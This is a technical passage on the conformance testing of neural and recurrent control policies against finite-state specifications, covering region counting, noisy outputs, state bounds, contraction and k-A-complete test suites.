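The number of regions is harder to deal with, and even its definition varies. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons that has three, four, five or seven regions, depending on which of six common definitions is used. Counting every pattern of active neurons gives seven, although the network computes only three different linear functions. A tester can safely use the finer division, but it produces superfluous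 inputs.

Under all six definitions, counting regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard, and under common assumptions no efficient algorithm can approximate the number even within an exponential factor. These are worst-case results, and several programs do enumerate regions, for instance by moving from one region to its neighbours or by searching only a bounded part of the input space. A tester can use them on a small network with few inputs.

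Typical networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that bounds the average number at the start of training by the number of neurons raised to the number of inputs. For 192 neurons, the size of the largest policies trained in the paper, this bound is 36,864 with two inputs. With 17 inputs, a plausible number of sensor readings for a walking robot, it is about 6.5 × 10³⁸. A trained policy may have fewer regions than this, but the bound leaves no basis for assuming a manageable number.

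Cohan and colleagues counted the regions that trained policies for four simulated movement tasks cross during an episode. The count is exact and takes little computation, because the program examines only the line segments between successive observations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the number of crossings along a fixed path rose by about 50 per cent during training. A tester can use the same technique to collect the guards that matter in ordinary operation. The technique misses regions away from the recorded paths, so the list cannot serve as the complete set G.

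Memory causes a more basic problem because the guards change with the hidden state. Suppose a neuron in a recurrent policy is active when x + h > 5, where x is the input and h is a number in the hidden state. Its boundary lies at x = 5 − h, so every value of h produces a different guard. The list of guards is finite only if finitely many hidden-state values matter. The assumption about guards therefore depends on the assumption about states. LSTM networks also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so they have no linear regions to enumerate. An LSTM policy with a few discrete actions still divides its input space, but the boundaries are curved.

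Static analysis works for the train controller but helps little for a neural network. A program's branching conditions are visible in its text, and a set G′ of them creates at most 2^|G′| classes. If each of 64 neurons in a network's first layer counts as one condition, the limit is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Many of these combinations cannot occur, but finding the ones that can is the same enumeration problem.

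### Choosing the classes by hand

Testers usually define the classes from the requirements. They may sort camera frames into "path clear" and "person seen", then divide these further by lighting or distance. The suite is then complete only if, in every state, the policy responds to all frames in a class with the same output and equivalent next states. The policy that stops below 4.2 metres violates this condition. Raising k does not help, because longer sequences of the same frames still do not reveal the misplaced boundary.

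Trying several frames from each class can refute the assumption but not confirm it. With a recurrent policy, the tester should also continue each trial with the separating sequences, because a difference between two frames may not appear until a few steps later.

Some of the train controller's tests contain physically odd jumps. In one example from Eder and colleagues, the train appears close to its destination at the second step and far from it at the third. Such a jump is harmless for code that evaluates each input by explicit conditions, but a recurrent policy may respond to the jump itself. If the tester turns a sequence of classes into a sequence of unrelated frames, the policy may enter hidden states that never occur on the road, and it may respond differently than it would to continuous footage of the same events.

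*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) also proposes calculating the classes from the trained network, in this case for a camera system that detects obstacles on railway tracks. Two obstacle images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without altering the network's result. The images that the network classifies as obstacles form several disconnected classes, because some pairs can be joined only through images classified as "no obstacle". The calculation uses smooth approximations of the network's layers.

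These classes describe what the network recognises, so a real obstacle that it misses belongs to none of them. To look for such gaps, the method draws random obstacle images from a large database until every known class has appeared. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the developers retrain the network and calculate new classes. With 100 equally common classes, it takes about 519 images on average to see every class. If one class makes up one image in 10,000, the average is at least 10,000 images. The test estimates how often the detector fails but does not prove that its classes are complete.

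### Noisy outputs

When the tester measures a speed or a temperature, a small deviation should not fail the policy, so the tester accepts any output within a threshold t of the expected one. Hierons and Mousavi (2025) show in *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* that this tolerance breaks the W-, Wp- and HSI-methods.

Their example is a thermostat with a threshold of half a degree and two states, whose temperature readings are 19 and 20 degrees. An implementation state that reads 19.5 passes as either one, even though the two readings differ by more than the threshold. The completeness proof counts the implementation's states by showing that the state cover reaches n different ones, and this count fails if a single state can pass for two.

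**Strong separability** removes the ambiguity. An input sequence strongly separates two specification states if no implementation state could be within the threshold t of both on that sequence. For a single numerical output, this means that the two expected values must differ by more than 2t. The temperature readings differ by exactly 2t, so they do not meet this condition. The command to switch the heater strongly separates the states because one outputs "on" and the other "off".

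The adapted HSI-method builds the suite as before but identifies states only by sequences that strongly separate them. Hierons and Mousavi prove that the suite is m-complete for conformance within the threshold, and the result extends to the W- and Wp-methods. In one faulty thermostat, three switch commands give on, off, off instead of on, off, on. With k = 0, the HSI suite finds this fault if it uses the switch command to identify states. It misses the fault if it uses temperature readings, because the reading in the wrong state is within half a degree of the expected value.

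The vehicle meets the new condition because, with a threshold of 0.1 metres per second, any reading of 5 metres or more produces an output of at least 0.5 metres per second in D and zero in the waiting states. In general, identifying sequences can be as long as n(n − 1)/2 inputs instead of n − 1, or 276 instead of 23 for a specification with 24 states. Some specifications have states that no sequence strongly separates. The method does not apply to these specifications unless better instruments or averaging over repeated runs lowers the threshold.

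The theorem about representative inputs assumes exact outputs, so a tester cannot simply combine it with a threshold. At 10.5 metres, the functions y = 0.1x and y = 1 give 1.05 and 1. An exact comparison distinguishes these outputs, but a comparison with a threshold of 0.1 does not, even though the functions could be far apart at other inputs. The tester should at least choose inputs at which the functions differ widely, but the combined method would still need its own completeness proof.

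### Randomised policies

Hierons and Mousavi's framework also handles policies that sample their actions, by treating the expected output as a probability distribution. The tester repeats each sequence and compares the observed frequencies with that distribution. More repetitions allow a smaller threshold.

Rare actions require many repeated runs. An action with probability 0.01 appears at least once in N independent runs with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which first reaches 95 per cent at N = 299. Repeating each of the 6,144 sequences in the vehicle's suite at k = 10 that many times would take about 1.8 million runs. Even after removing tests that are prefixes of others, running the suite at ten readings a second would take about 20 days instead of 97 minutes.

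The 95 per cent applies to each sequence separately, so if every sequence had one such action, the tester would still expect to miss it in about 300 of them. Seeing the action in every sequence with 95 per cent probability takes 1,164 runs per sequence, or about 7.2 million in total. If a fault appears only when the policy takes two independent actions of probability 0.01 in the same run, a single sequence needs almost 30,000 runs.

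The framework also assumes that only the output is random and that the current state and input determine the next state. Many recurrent policies receive their previous action as part of the next observation, so repeated runs of the same sequence can pass through different states. The observed frequencies then mix the behaviour of several states.

If the tester can read the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions, they can avoid most of the repetition. These probabilities are a deterministic, continuous output, so the tester can compare them within a threshold. If the policy's actions affect its later state, the tester can force each action in turn and treat it as part of the input, although this enlarges the alphabet. Switching off sampling is simpler, but the results then apply only to a policy that always takes its most probable action.

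### What the tester may claim

If a program's guards, output functions and state count are known from its code, passing the suite proves that it conforms on every input, including the infinitely many untested ones. If the tester has only assumed the guards and output functions, the conformance claim should list them as assumptions. The vehicle that passes with the readings 2, 4.6 and 20 then either conforms, has more states than the bound allows, or uses a guard or output function outside the stated lists.

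Testing a neural policy with hand-chosen classes supports a narrower claim that, within the state bound, the policy behaves correctly on every sequence of the frames actually used. Extending this claim to all frames in a class requires evidence that the policy treats them alike, and sampling can provide only probabilistic evidence. With noisy outputs, the tester may claim conformance within the threshold if the identifying sequences strongly separate the states. If the policy samples its actions, the tester must also report the number of repetitions and the lowest probability an action could have and still probably appear in them.

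## Whether a recurrent policy's states can be bounded

A recurrent policy has finite memory, so its number of states always has some bound m. For example, a hidden vector of 128 numbers of 32 bits each has 4,096 bits, so it can take at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ values, about 10¹²³³. If the policy is deterministic and stores nothing else, it is a finite state machine with at most that many states. An LSTM also stores a memory cell vector of the same length, which raises the limit to 2⁸¹⁹².

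Nobody can run a suite for these numbers, or even for a much smaller network. A policy that stores a single 8-bit number can have 256 states. With the vehicle's three-state specification, that allows k = 253 extra states, and the W-method needs about 6 × 10⁷⁶ tests. A useful bound therefore has to come from something other than memory size.

### Configurations and distinguishable states

A configuration is one exact value of everything the policy stores. Since only distinguishable states count, m may be far smaller than the number of configurations. The formal basis is the Nerode relation, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets out for machines that accept or reject strings. Two input histories are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same verdict after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise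 a language exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. The same definition applies to a policy, with outputs in place of verdicts, and m must be at least the number of classes.

The distance between two hidden vectors does not determine whether they belong to the same class. Two vectors that differ only in the seventh decimal place can lead to different actions later. If each update multiplies the difference by 1.5, a gap of 10⁻⁷ exceeds 0.01 after 29 steps.

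### What tests reveal about the number

A tester can find a lower bound on the number of states in a policy by observing only its inputs and outputs. The tester picks some input histories and some continuations, runs every history followed by every continuation, and records the outputs from the continuations in a table with one row per history. Histories with different rows lead to distinguishable states, so the policy has at least as many states as the table has different rows.

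Take the faulty vehicle F_5, which wrongly moves off at the first clear reading after five or more consecutive p readings. It has seven states. Suppose the tester uses the histories empty, p, pp, ppp and pc, with the continuations c, cc and pc:

| History | Outputs on c | Outputs on cc | Outputs on pc |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | G | G, G | S, S |
| p, pp or ppp | S | S, S | S, S |
| pc | S | S, G | S, S |

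There are three different rows, as the tester would expect from the specification. The history pppp adds a fourth row, because the continuation pc then completes a run of five and the vehicle outputs S, G. With histories up to ppppp and continuations up to ppppc, all seven states appear.

The count stayed at three until a run reached five readings. For F_30, it stays at three until a run reaches thirty, so a count that has stopped rising is not evidence of an upper bound.

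A tester who can read the hidden vector can also have a program search for every reachable configuration. The program starts from the initial configuration, applies every possible input, stores each new configuration and repeats the process from there. If the search ends because every input leads to a stored configuration, the number stored is a proven upper bound on the number of states. With ordinary 32-bit numbers the search rarely ends, because almost every new history can produce a slightly different vector, and thirty binary readings allow 2³⁰ histories. The search is more likely to end with coarser, quantised arithmetic.

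### What recurrent networks can compute

The best-known theoretical result suggests that no bound exists. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the early 1990s that a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of an unrestricted computer. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) gives the conditions as rational weights and infinite numerical precision, which let the network simulate a finite machine with two stacks. Such a machine is as powerful as a Turing machine.

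The construction stores a whole stack of bits in one number g between 0 and 1. To push a 0, the network replaces g with g/4 + 1/4, and to push a 1, it uses g/4 + 3/4. The top bit is 0 if g is below one half and 1 otherwise. Each push needs more binary digits, and *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) estimates that 32-bit numbers run out of precision after roughly 15 zeros. The simulation also reads the entire input before computing with no limit on the number of steps, whereas a policy has a fixed amount of computation for each reading. A trained policy is therefore not a Turing machine in practice, and the theorem does not rule out a bound on its states.

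Weiss and colleagues studied networks under more realistic conditions, with finite precision and computation time proportional to the length of the input. The architectures then differ in whether they can count. An LSTM updates each number in its memory cell by the rule

c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · z

where the forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed value z lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1 and z at 1 or −1, the cell counts up or down by one. With both at 0, it resets. The gates reach these extreme values easily, because their activation functions flatten out there.

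A GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, keeps its hidden numbers between −1 and 1 because it replaces each one with a weighted average of the old number and a proposal in that range. A simple tanh network squeezes its hidden numbers into the same range. Both can count as far as training required, but their counting fails soon beyond that point. A simple network with ReLU units has no upper limit on its values and can count, but it is notoriously hard to train.

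LSTMs also learn to count. Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTM and GRU networks to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, so a test at twice its training length would have found no errors. Beyond 256, it rejected strings with equal counts and accepted those with one b too many, because its gates were not quite saturated. It might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b, and the error grows with length. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39, well within its training range. On 1,000 test strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87 per cent.

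According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), Merrill and colleagues examined in 2020 whether finite-state-machine computations can express a network's update. In an account of networks as automata, Merrill scales up the weights until every gate is fully open or fully closed. In that limit, a tanh network or a GRU has a fixed number of states however long the input is, while the number of configurations an LSTM can reach grows with the input.

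Even the favourable result gives no practical bound. If each of 128 tanh units can settle at −1 or 1, the network may have up to 2¹²⁸ states, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Papers also define "finite precision" differently. Weiss and colleagues treat counting as unbounded, although a 32-bit floating-point counter that rises in steps of one stops at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number. Other authors fix the number of bits strictly and classify the same ReLU networks as finite automata. The choice of definition hardly matters to a tester, because at ten readings a second the counter would take about 19 days to stop.

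The course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) cite Minsky's 1967 theorem that a simple ReLU network with integer weights can recognise any language that a finite automaton recognises. So for any n, there is a recurrent policy with exactly n distinguishable states, but training may not find it.

### How a counter produces the fault F_r

A slow drift in one memory cell is enough to make a network behave like a faulty vehicle F_r, even if the network has learned no rule about runs of r readings. Suppose a person is standing in front of the vehicle, and the policy would score S 0.6 higher than G if the next reading were clear. Suppose also that each further p raises the cell slightly, which adds 0.02 to the score for G. After about thirty such readings, S no longer scores higher than G, and the vehicle moves off at the first clear reading, as F_30 does.

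With a drift of 0.0001 instead, the fault appears after about 6,000 readings, or ten minutes. If nobody stood still for ten minutes during training, nothing in training discouraged the fault. A run of 6,000 p readings followed by c exposes it. Long constant runs and long repetitions of short patterns are therefore worth adding to any test suite for an LSTM policy, although they cover only the combinations the tester thought of.

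GRU and tanh policies can also count, though over a limited range, so they can have the same fault for smaller r. The architecture affects how large r can plausibly become, but does not limit r to very small values.

### Linear recurrent and state-space models

Many recent long-context models, including state-space models such as Mamba, use a simpler kind of recurrence. For a given input, they multiply the old hidden vector by a matrix and add a constant vector to get the new one. This affine update allows fast parallel training.

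State-space models show the same split between finite and infinite precision. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) show that with fixed-width arithmetic these models recognise only languages that a finite automaton can recognise, while unbounded precision also allows them to count. Again, the result concerns whether the number of states is finite, not whether it is small.

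Architecture can also prevent a policy from following a specification on long inputs. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the early models S4 and Mamba can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Under standard conjectures, that excludes some forms of state tracking, such as following five objects through many rearrangements. Models whose matrices mix the hidden numbers and change with the input can track the objects. The vehicle's waiting rule is much easier, because its output depends only on the last three readings. If an architecture cannot express a specification at every length, the policy must go wrong beyond some length, and short tests may miss the failure.

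Even if an affine model can express the specification, it cannot correct certain errors, as Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. Suppose the vehicle has an emergency button. Once someone presses it, the vehicle must stay stopped until a technician unlocks it, however many clear readings follow. A clear reading c must therefore leave both the driving state and the locked state unchanged. Let v and w be the hidden vectors for these states, and let the update on c turn h into Ah + b. If Av + b = v and Aw + b = w, subtraction gives A(v − w) = v − w. The update therefore preserves any error along the line through v and w, including one that moves the hidden vector from one state towards the other.

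Small errors in a trained model then add up. Suppose v and w are one unit apart and each clear reading pushes the vector 0.001 units towards the wrong one. After 500 readings, the vector reaches the midpoint. The driving and locked states are no longer the only ones that matter, because after 400 readings the policy reacts differently to the next hundred than it did to the first hundred.

Chung and colleagues trained 13 types of network on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The tasks required exact state tracking, such as following the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. The tanh network and a network whose gates depend on its hidden state passed every task at length 1,000. Most affine models failed earlier. For example, a Mamba variant with signed factors reached length 100 with one layer and 200 with two on the three-object task.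 The point at which errors became comparable with the distance between states predicted the length at which each model failed, with a correlation of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures favour the networks because they come from the best of several configurations and random seeds, and a network passed if at least 90 per cent of its answers were correct. Conformance allows no errors, so even the tanh results do not show that the network matched its specification, but they suggest how a recurrent policy might have few distinguishable states. When Chung and colleagues disturbed the tanh network's hidden vector, the disturbance shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The network pulled nearby vectors together while keeping different states apart.

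To bound the number of states in a recurrent policy, someone would have to divide the reachable hidden vectors into regions and prove that, for each input, all vectors in a region give the same output and move to the same next region. The policy then has at most as many distinguishable states as there are regions. Methods that extract automata from networks usually find regions without proving either property.

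### Whether a program can check equivalence from the weights

If the network's parameters are known, a program might compare the network with its specification directly, without testing. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined how hard this comparison is for networks used as language models. Such a network assigns each string a weight by multiplying its scores for the successive symbols. The finite machine in the comparison is a probabilistic automaton, which also assigns each string a weight. A model is consistent if the weights of all strings are nonnegative and add up to one.

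| Question | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do both assign every string the same weight? | One hidden layer of ReLU units, rational weights, exact arithmetic, not necessarily consistent | Undecidable |
| Do they agree on all strings up to length m? | As above, with m written in binary | EXP-hard |
| Do they differ by more than c on some string? | Consistent, any computable activation function | Decidable |
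| Do they differ by more than c on some string up to a given length? | As in the previous row, including finite precision | NP-hard |

The undecidability proof uses an alphabet with the single letter a. The network simulates a Turing machine as it reads a's, and one neuron changes from 0 to 1 if the machine halts. Until that neuron changes, the network assigns the same weights as a one-state finite automaton. The network and the automaton are equivalent if and only if the Turing machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

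The same construction works for a policy that outputs G when the halting neuron is 1 and S otherwise, with a specification that requires S at every step. A program that could decide conformance for all such policies would solve the halting problem. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether their results for ReLU networks extend to sigmoid and tanh units.

Checking a deployed 32-bit policy against its specification is still decidable. A program could in principle explore every pair of a specification state and a network configuration, at most n · 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of them, and report the first disagreement, but this would take too long to be practical. The NP-hardness result is less relevant than it looks, because the network in its proof has no memory. The hardness comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths for one string, whereas a Mealy machine follows only one.

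Results for state-space models show that the difficulty lies in the network itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) ask whether any input sequence makes a model accept. For a safety test, "accept" could mean that the vehicle moves when its rule requires it to stop. The problem is undecidable in general. With fixed-width arithmetic it is decidable, and either PSPACE-complete or solvable in exponential space, depending on how the bit width is written. Limiting the input to a given number of steps makes it NP-complete if the length is written in unary, so that the size of the problem grows with the number of steps. These are worst-case results, so a particular small network may be easy to check, but they rule out a general procedure that quickly finds the number of states, or confirms conformance, for every network a developer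 might supply.

### When old inputs fade

A recurrent policy's states are easiest to bound when the effect of old inputs dies away. This happens when the update is a contraction with rate ρ < 1, meaning that applying the same input to any two hidden vectors leaves them at most ρ times as far apart as before. If two histories end in the same L inputs, their hidden vectors are then at most ρᴸ · D apart, where D is the diameter of the set of possible hidden vectors.

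In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (2003), Hammer and Tiño proved that a recurrent network with small weights and a squashing activation function has a contracting update. A definite memory machine's output depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs, and such a machine can approximate the network as closely as desired on inputs of any length. Contracting networks can also simulate every definite memory machine. The vehicle's specification is a definite memory machine because it requires G exactly when the current reading and the two before it are c, counting readings before the start as c.

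The approximation alone doesn't bound the number of states. The theorem, which Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, derive step by step, makes the two outputs close but not identical, and two scores that differ by a millionth can still fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The tester therefore also needs a decision margin μ, a distance such that moving any reachable hidden vector by up to μ never changes the next action. Two histories with the same last L inputs then lead to equivalent states if

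ρᴸ · D ≤ μ, or L ≥ ln(D/μ) / ln(1/ρ).

They give the same next action, and because further inputs bring the vectors still closer, they give the same actions from then on.

With a contraction rate of 0.9, a diameter of 2 and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives ln 200 / ln(1/0.9) = 50.3, so the window is 51 steps. With two inputs there are 2⁵¹ windows, about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. Histories shorter than 51 readings roughly double the number of possible states. The window depends strongly on the rate:

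| Contraction rate | Window in steps | Windows with two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 256 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 16.8 million |
| 0.9 | 51 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.95 | 104 | 2.0 × 10³¹ |
| 0.99 | 528 | 8.8 × 10¹⁵⁸ |

The diameter matters less, because the window grows only with the logarithm of the diameter. A single tanh unit has a diameter of 2, as does a larger tanh network if distance means the largest difference in any one unit. With Euclidean distance, 128 tanh units have a diameter of up to 22.6, which lengthens the window at rate 0.9 from 51 to 74 steps.

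The policy's window is much more informative for testing than its state count. At rate 0.5, after any long history, the policy acts on the next reading as it would if it had been reset and had received only the last eight readings. Running all 2⁹ = 512 sequences of nine readings is therefore a complete test of the vehicle. At rate 0.9, the same approach needs 2⁵² sequences of 52 readings, which would take about 143 years at a million tests a second. Using the state counts in the W-method would be a mistake. Even at rate 0.5, where the policy has at most 511 distinguishable states, including those after short histories, a W-suite for that bound has more than 10¹⁵³ tests.

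For a short window, the tester can also calculate the decision margin instead of assuming it. A program computes the scores for G and S after each of the 256 windows and each possible next reading, then checks that the remaining uncertainty in the hidden vector is too small to change which score is higher in any case. This enumeration is also infeasible for 2⁵¹ windows.

A contraction rules out large counters. After 51 p readings, another p cannot change later behaviour, so the policy cannot have the fault F_r for any r above 51. One test of 51 p readings followed by c therefore excludes the whole family of faults F_r.

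However, a contracting policy cannot implement the emergency lock. If someone presses the button and 51 clear readings follow, the policy acts as if nobody had pressed it. At ten readings a second, the lock lasts about five seconds. It also cannot meet any other specification that requires it to remember something for an unlimited time, such as whether it has received an odd or even number of messages. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to decide first whether it needs such memory.

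### Whether trained networks contract

The update of a simple tanh network is a contraction if the spectral norm of the recurrent weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is below one, which is easy to check. Developers usually start training with small weights, so an untrained network often meets this condition, but training may raise the norm to one or above. Tiňo and colleagues describe a comparison between fully trained networks and predictors built on untrained networks. Full training brought only a slight improvement on measurements from a laser, which finite-memory models predict well. The trained networks did much better on an artificial language with deeply nested structures, because that task needs longer memory.

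In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) trained tanh networks and LSTMs without constraints on four sequence tasks, and none of the networks was a contraction. On a music task, the measured stretching factor was about 3.5 for models trained on short sequences and 1.5 for those trained on longer ones.

Their sufficient condition for LSTMs is strict. If the forget gate never exceeds 0.9, the condition requires the absolute values in each row of the gate's recurrent weight matrix to sum to less than 0.01. With 128 units, they must average less than 0.00008. Even then, the proof covers several updates taken together, not each update individually. The condition also excludes the counting mechanism, which needs a forget gate at 1.

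Miller and Hardt then retrained the networks and enforced the conditions after every update of the weights. The tanh networks performed about as well as before. The LSTMs lost nothing on music and little on labelling travel requests, but they became noticeably worse at language modelling:

| Task and measure | Unconstrained LSTM | Contracting LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Music (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 8.5 | 8.5 |
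| Travel requests (F1 score, higher is better) | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words (perplexity, lower is better) | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.4 | 1.9 |

None of these tasks is a control task, so the constraint may affect a vehicle policy's performance differently. A constrained network can also still have a long window. A spectral norm just below one satisfies the condition, but at a rate of 0.99 the window is already 528 steps, so a tester needs the developer to enforce a much lower rate.

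Miller and Hardt also found that their unconstrained LSTM language models behaved like contractions on ordinary data, over blocks of about 80 steps for the character model and 100 for the word model. They used gradient ascent to search for pairs of hidden vectors that moved apart on inputs from the dataset. The search can miss the worst pair, and the models may behave differently on unusual input sequences. Even if every 80-step block multiplied distances by 0.9 on every input, the window in the example above would grow from 51 to 4,080 steps.

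The contraction rate can be simpler to establish for a one-layer state-space policy with a finite input alphabet. If each input multiplies every hidden number by a fixed factor and then adds a constant, the rate is the largest absolute value of those factors over all inputs. A policy with several layers requires a proof for the layers' combined update.

### What the tester may claim

A supplier's conformance claim fails if it assumes at most ten states and the tester's table has eleven different rows, even if the policy passed every test in the suite. Finding only three different rows after a long search does not justify setting m, the assumed maximum number of states, to three.

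A tester who has proven a contraction can make an unconditional claim if they have also established the diameter and the decision margin and have run every input sequence one step longer than the window. They should report the distance measure and the set of inputs to which the contraction rate applies. A rate estimated from recorded data supports a claim about that data only.

Without contraction or a similar property, as with an ordinary LSTM, passing a complete test suite still shows only that the policy either conforms or exceeds the state bound. An engineer may have good reason to think conventional control software is unlikely to exceed the bound, but a slight drift in one memory cell is enough for a network that can count to do so.

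## Fault models that do not rest on a bare count of states

The W-method's proof uses the state bound only to show that every state of the implementation is within k inputs of a state reached by the state cover A. Vaandrager and Melse assume this directly and do not limit the number of states. Under their assumption, some well-known test suites rule out far more faulty machines than their inventors claimed, without any added tests.

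### States within reach of a known scenario

For a set A of input sequences and a number k, the fault domain U_k^A contains every Mealy machine in which each state can be reached by some sequence from A followed by at most k further inputs. In a talk in August 2025, Vaandrager and Melse described A as behaviour that the implementer will certainly try to support, such as the normal course of a protocol. Mistakes may add many states, but the tester assumes that each added state is at most k inputs away from that behaviour.

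This condition alone leaves out some automata with no more states than the specification, as Kocsis and colleagues show with an example where k = 0. Suppose a faulty vehicle stays in its start state on p. Then two sequences in A = {empty, p, pc}, the empty one and p, reach the same state, and another state may be more than k steps from any state that A reaches. Such a vehicle is easy to catch, because the specification requires different responses after those two sequences. Vaandrager and Melse therefore add to the domain every machine in which two different sequences of A reach equivalent states.

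A suite that is complete for both groups is k-A-complete. Together, the groups include every machine with at most n + k states, so a k-A-complete suite is also m-complete for m = n + k.

The domain also includes much larger machines. With n sequences in A and d inputs, A has nd continuations by one input. Of these, n − 1 are themselves in A, which leaves nd − n + 1 that may reach new states. Each further step can multiply the number of new states by d, so the largest machines in U_k^A have

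n + (1 + d + … + d^(k−1)) · (nd − n + 1) states.

Vaandrager and Melse apply this to a model of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs. For k = 2, a state bound admits implementations with up to 57 states, and the new domain admits some with up to 9,309. The W-suite is the same in both cases, with 55 · 13³ = 120,835 longest sequences for each sequence in W.

### What the suite must contain

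Vaandrager and Melse state their condition for k-A-completeness in terms of a tree in which each node is the beginning of some test and each branch is labelled with the output that the specification requires. Two nodes are apart if the same input sequence follows both in the tree but the required outputs differ. An implementation that passes the suite produces the required outputs, so it must reach different states at nodes that are apart.

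The suite is k-A-complete if the tree meets four requirements:

- The sequences in A are nodes, one for each state of the specification, and they are pairwise apart.
- Every node up to k inputs beyond A continues with every possible input.
- Every node k + 1 inputs beyond A is apart from all but one of the nodes in A, which identifies the specification state it should match.
- Every node k + 1 inputs beyond A is also apart from each node 1 to k inputs beyond A, unless both match the same specification state.

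The last requirement stops one faulty state from passing for two different specification states. By assumption, every state of the implementation is reached by some node at most k inputs beyond A. A node one step further out must therefore reach a state that one of those nodes also reaches. If the two nodes matched different specification states, they would be apart, and the implementation would have to give two different responses to the same inputs from one state.

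The W-method meets this requirement because it continues every node with the same set W. The Wp- and HSI-methods meet it too, since any two nodes that should match different states share a separating sequence. The H-method compares two nodes only when one continues the other. This is enough when the fault model only bounds the number of states, but it can miss a faulty state that the implementation reaches along two separate branches.

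Two related methods, SPY and SPYH, also fall short. SPY reduces the number of tests by establishing that two sequences must lead to the same state, so that only one of them needs further testing. This step may depend on the state bound.

Vaandrager and Melse show the consequence for SPYH with a turnstile. It starts locked, a coin unlocks it, and a push on the unlocked bar lets one person through and locks it again. The specification has two states, and A consists of the empty sequence and a single coin. SPYH gives five tests that are complete for up to three states:

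- coin, coin, coin, push
- coin, coin, push, push
- coin, push, push, push
- push, coin, push, coin, push
- push, push, push

A faulty turnstile with five states passes every test in the suite. If the first customer inserts a coin and walks through, it takes the second customer's coin but stays locked. All its states lie within one input of A, so it belongs to the domain for k = 1. The sequence *coin, push, coin, push* exposes the fault, but the suite applies only another push after an initial *coin, push*. It applies a second coin only after *push, coin, push*, and the faulty turnstile works correctly after that sequence.

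The W-suite for one extra state contains the missing sequence. It has six tests with 22 inputs in all, compared with five tests and 20 inputs for SPYH, so SPYH saves only two inputs here.

A program can check the four requirements for an existing suite in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes in the suite's testing tree. Vaandrager and Melse consider this practical for k = 2 or 3 and a few dozen states and inputs, but not for trees with millions of nodes. A suite that fails the check may still be k-A-complete, because the requirements are sufficient but not necessary.

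### Branches are cheap, counters are not

For the delivery vehicle, the largest machines in the new domain have 2^(k+2) − 1 states, one fewer than the number of maximal tests in the W-suite:

| k | States allowed by a count | States allowed within reach of A | Maximal tests in the W-suite | Largest r for which F_r is in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
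| 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 127 | 128 | 6 |
| 10 | 13 | 4,095 | 4,096 | 11 |

The last column is the same for both kinds of bound. F_r has r − 1 extra states, which count consecutive p readings. These states form a single chain, so the last one lies r − 1 inputs beyond A. A guarantee that covers F_30 therefore still needs k = 29 and about 2.1 billion tests.

A policy that acts on its last L readings is much easier to test. Each extra reading it remembers can double the number of states but adds only one to the distance. This partly answers the objection that one more Boolean variable may double the state count, although a variable that changes only after a long run of readings still adds a long chain.

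The new domain therefore suits contracting networks. The example policy with a window of eight readings may have too many states for a W-suite based on a state count. But every state can be reached from the start within eight inputs, so k = 8 is enough and the W-suite has 1,024 tests, twice as many as the window alone requires.

If the policy is small enough for a program to find all its reachable configurations, a breadth-first search from the configurations that A reaches also gives a valid k, so the tester doesn't have to assume the distance.

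If the tester suspects a counter, they can add long runs to A. A lemma in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) justifies this. Let L be a set of sequences that together reach every state of both the specification and the implementation. A suite is complete if it continues each sequence in L with all of W, both directly and after each possible single input.

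Suppose the tester adds runs of 2 to 30 p readings to the vehicle's A, which then has 32 sequences. With k = 2, the domain includes every F_r up to F_32 and many faults that branch off during or just after a long run. The suite has at most 32 · 2³ = 256 tests, which take less than nine minutes at ten readings a second, excluding resets. These tests would still miss a fault that follows thirty readings in some irregular order.

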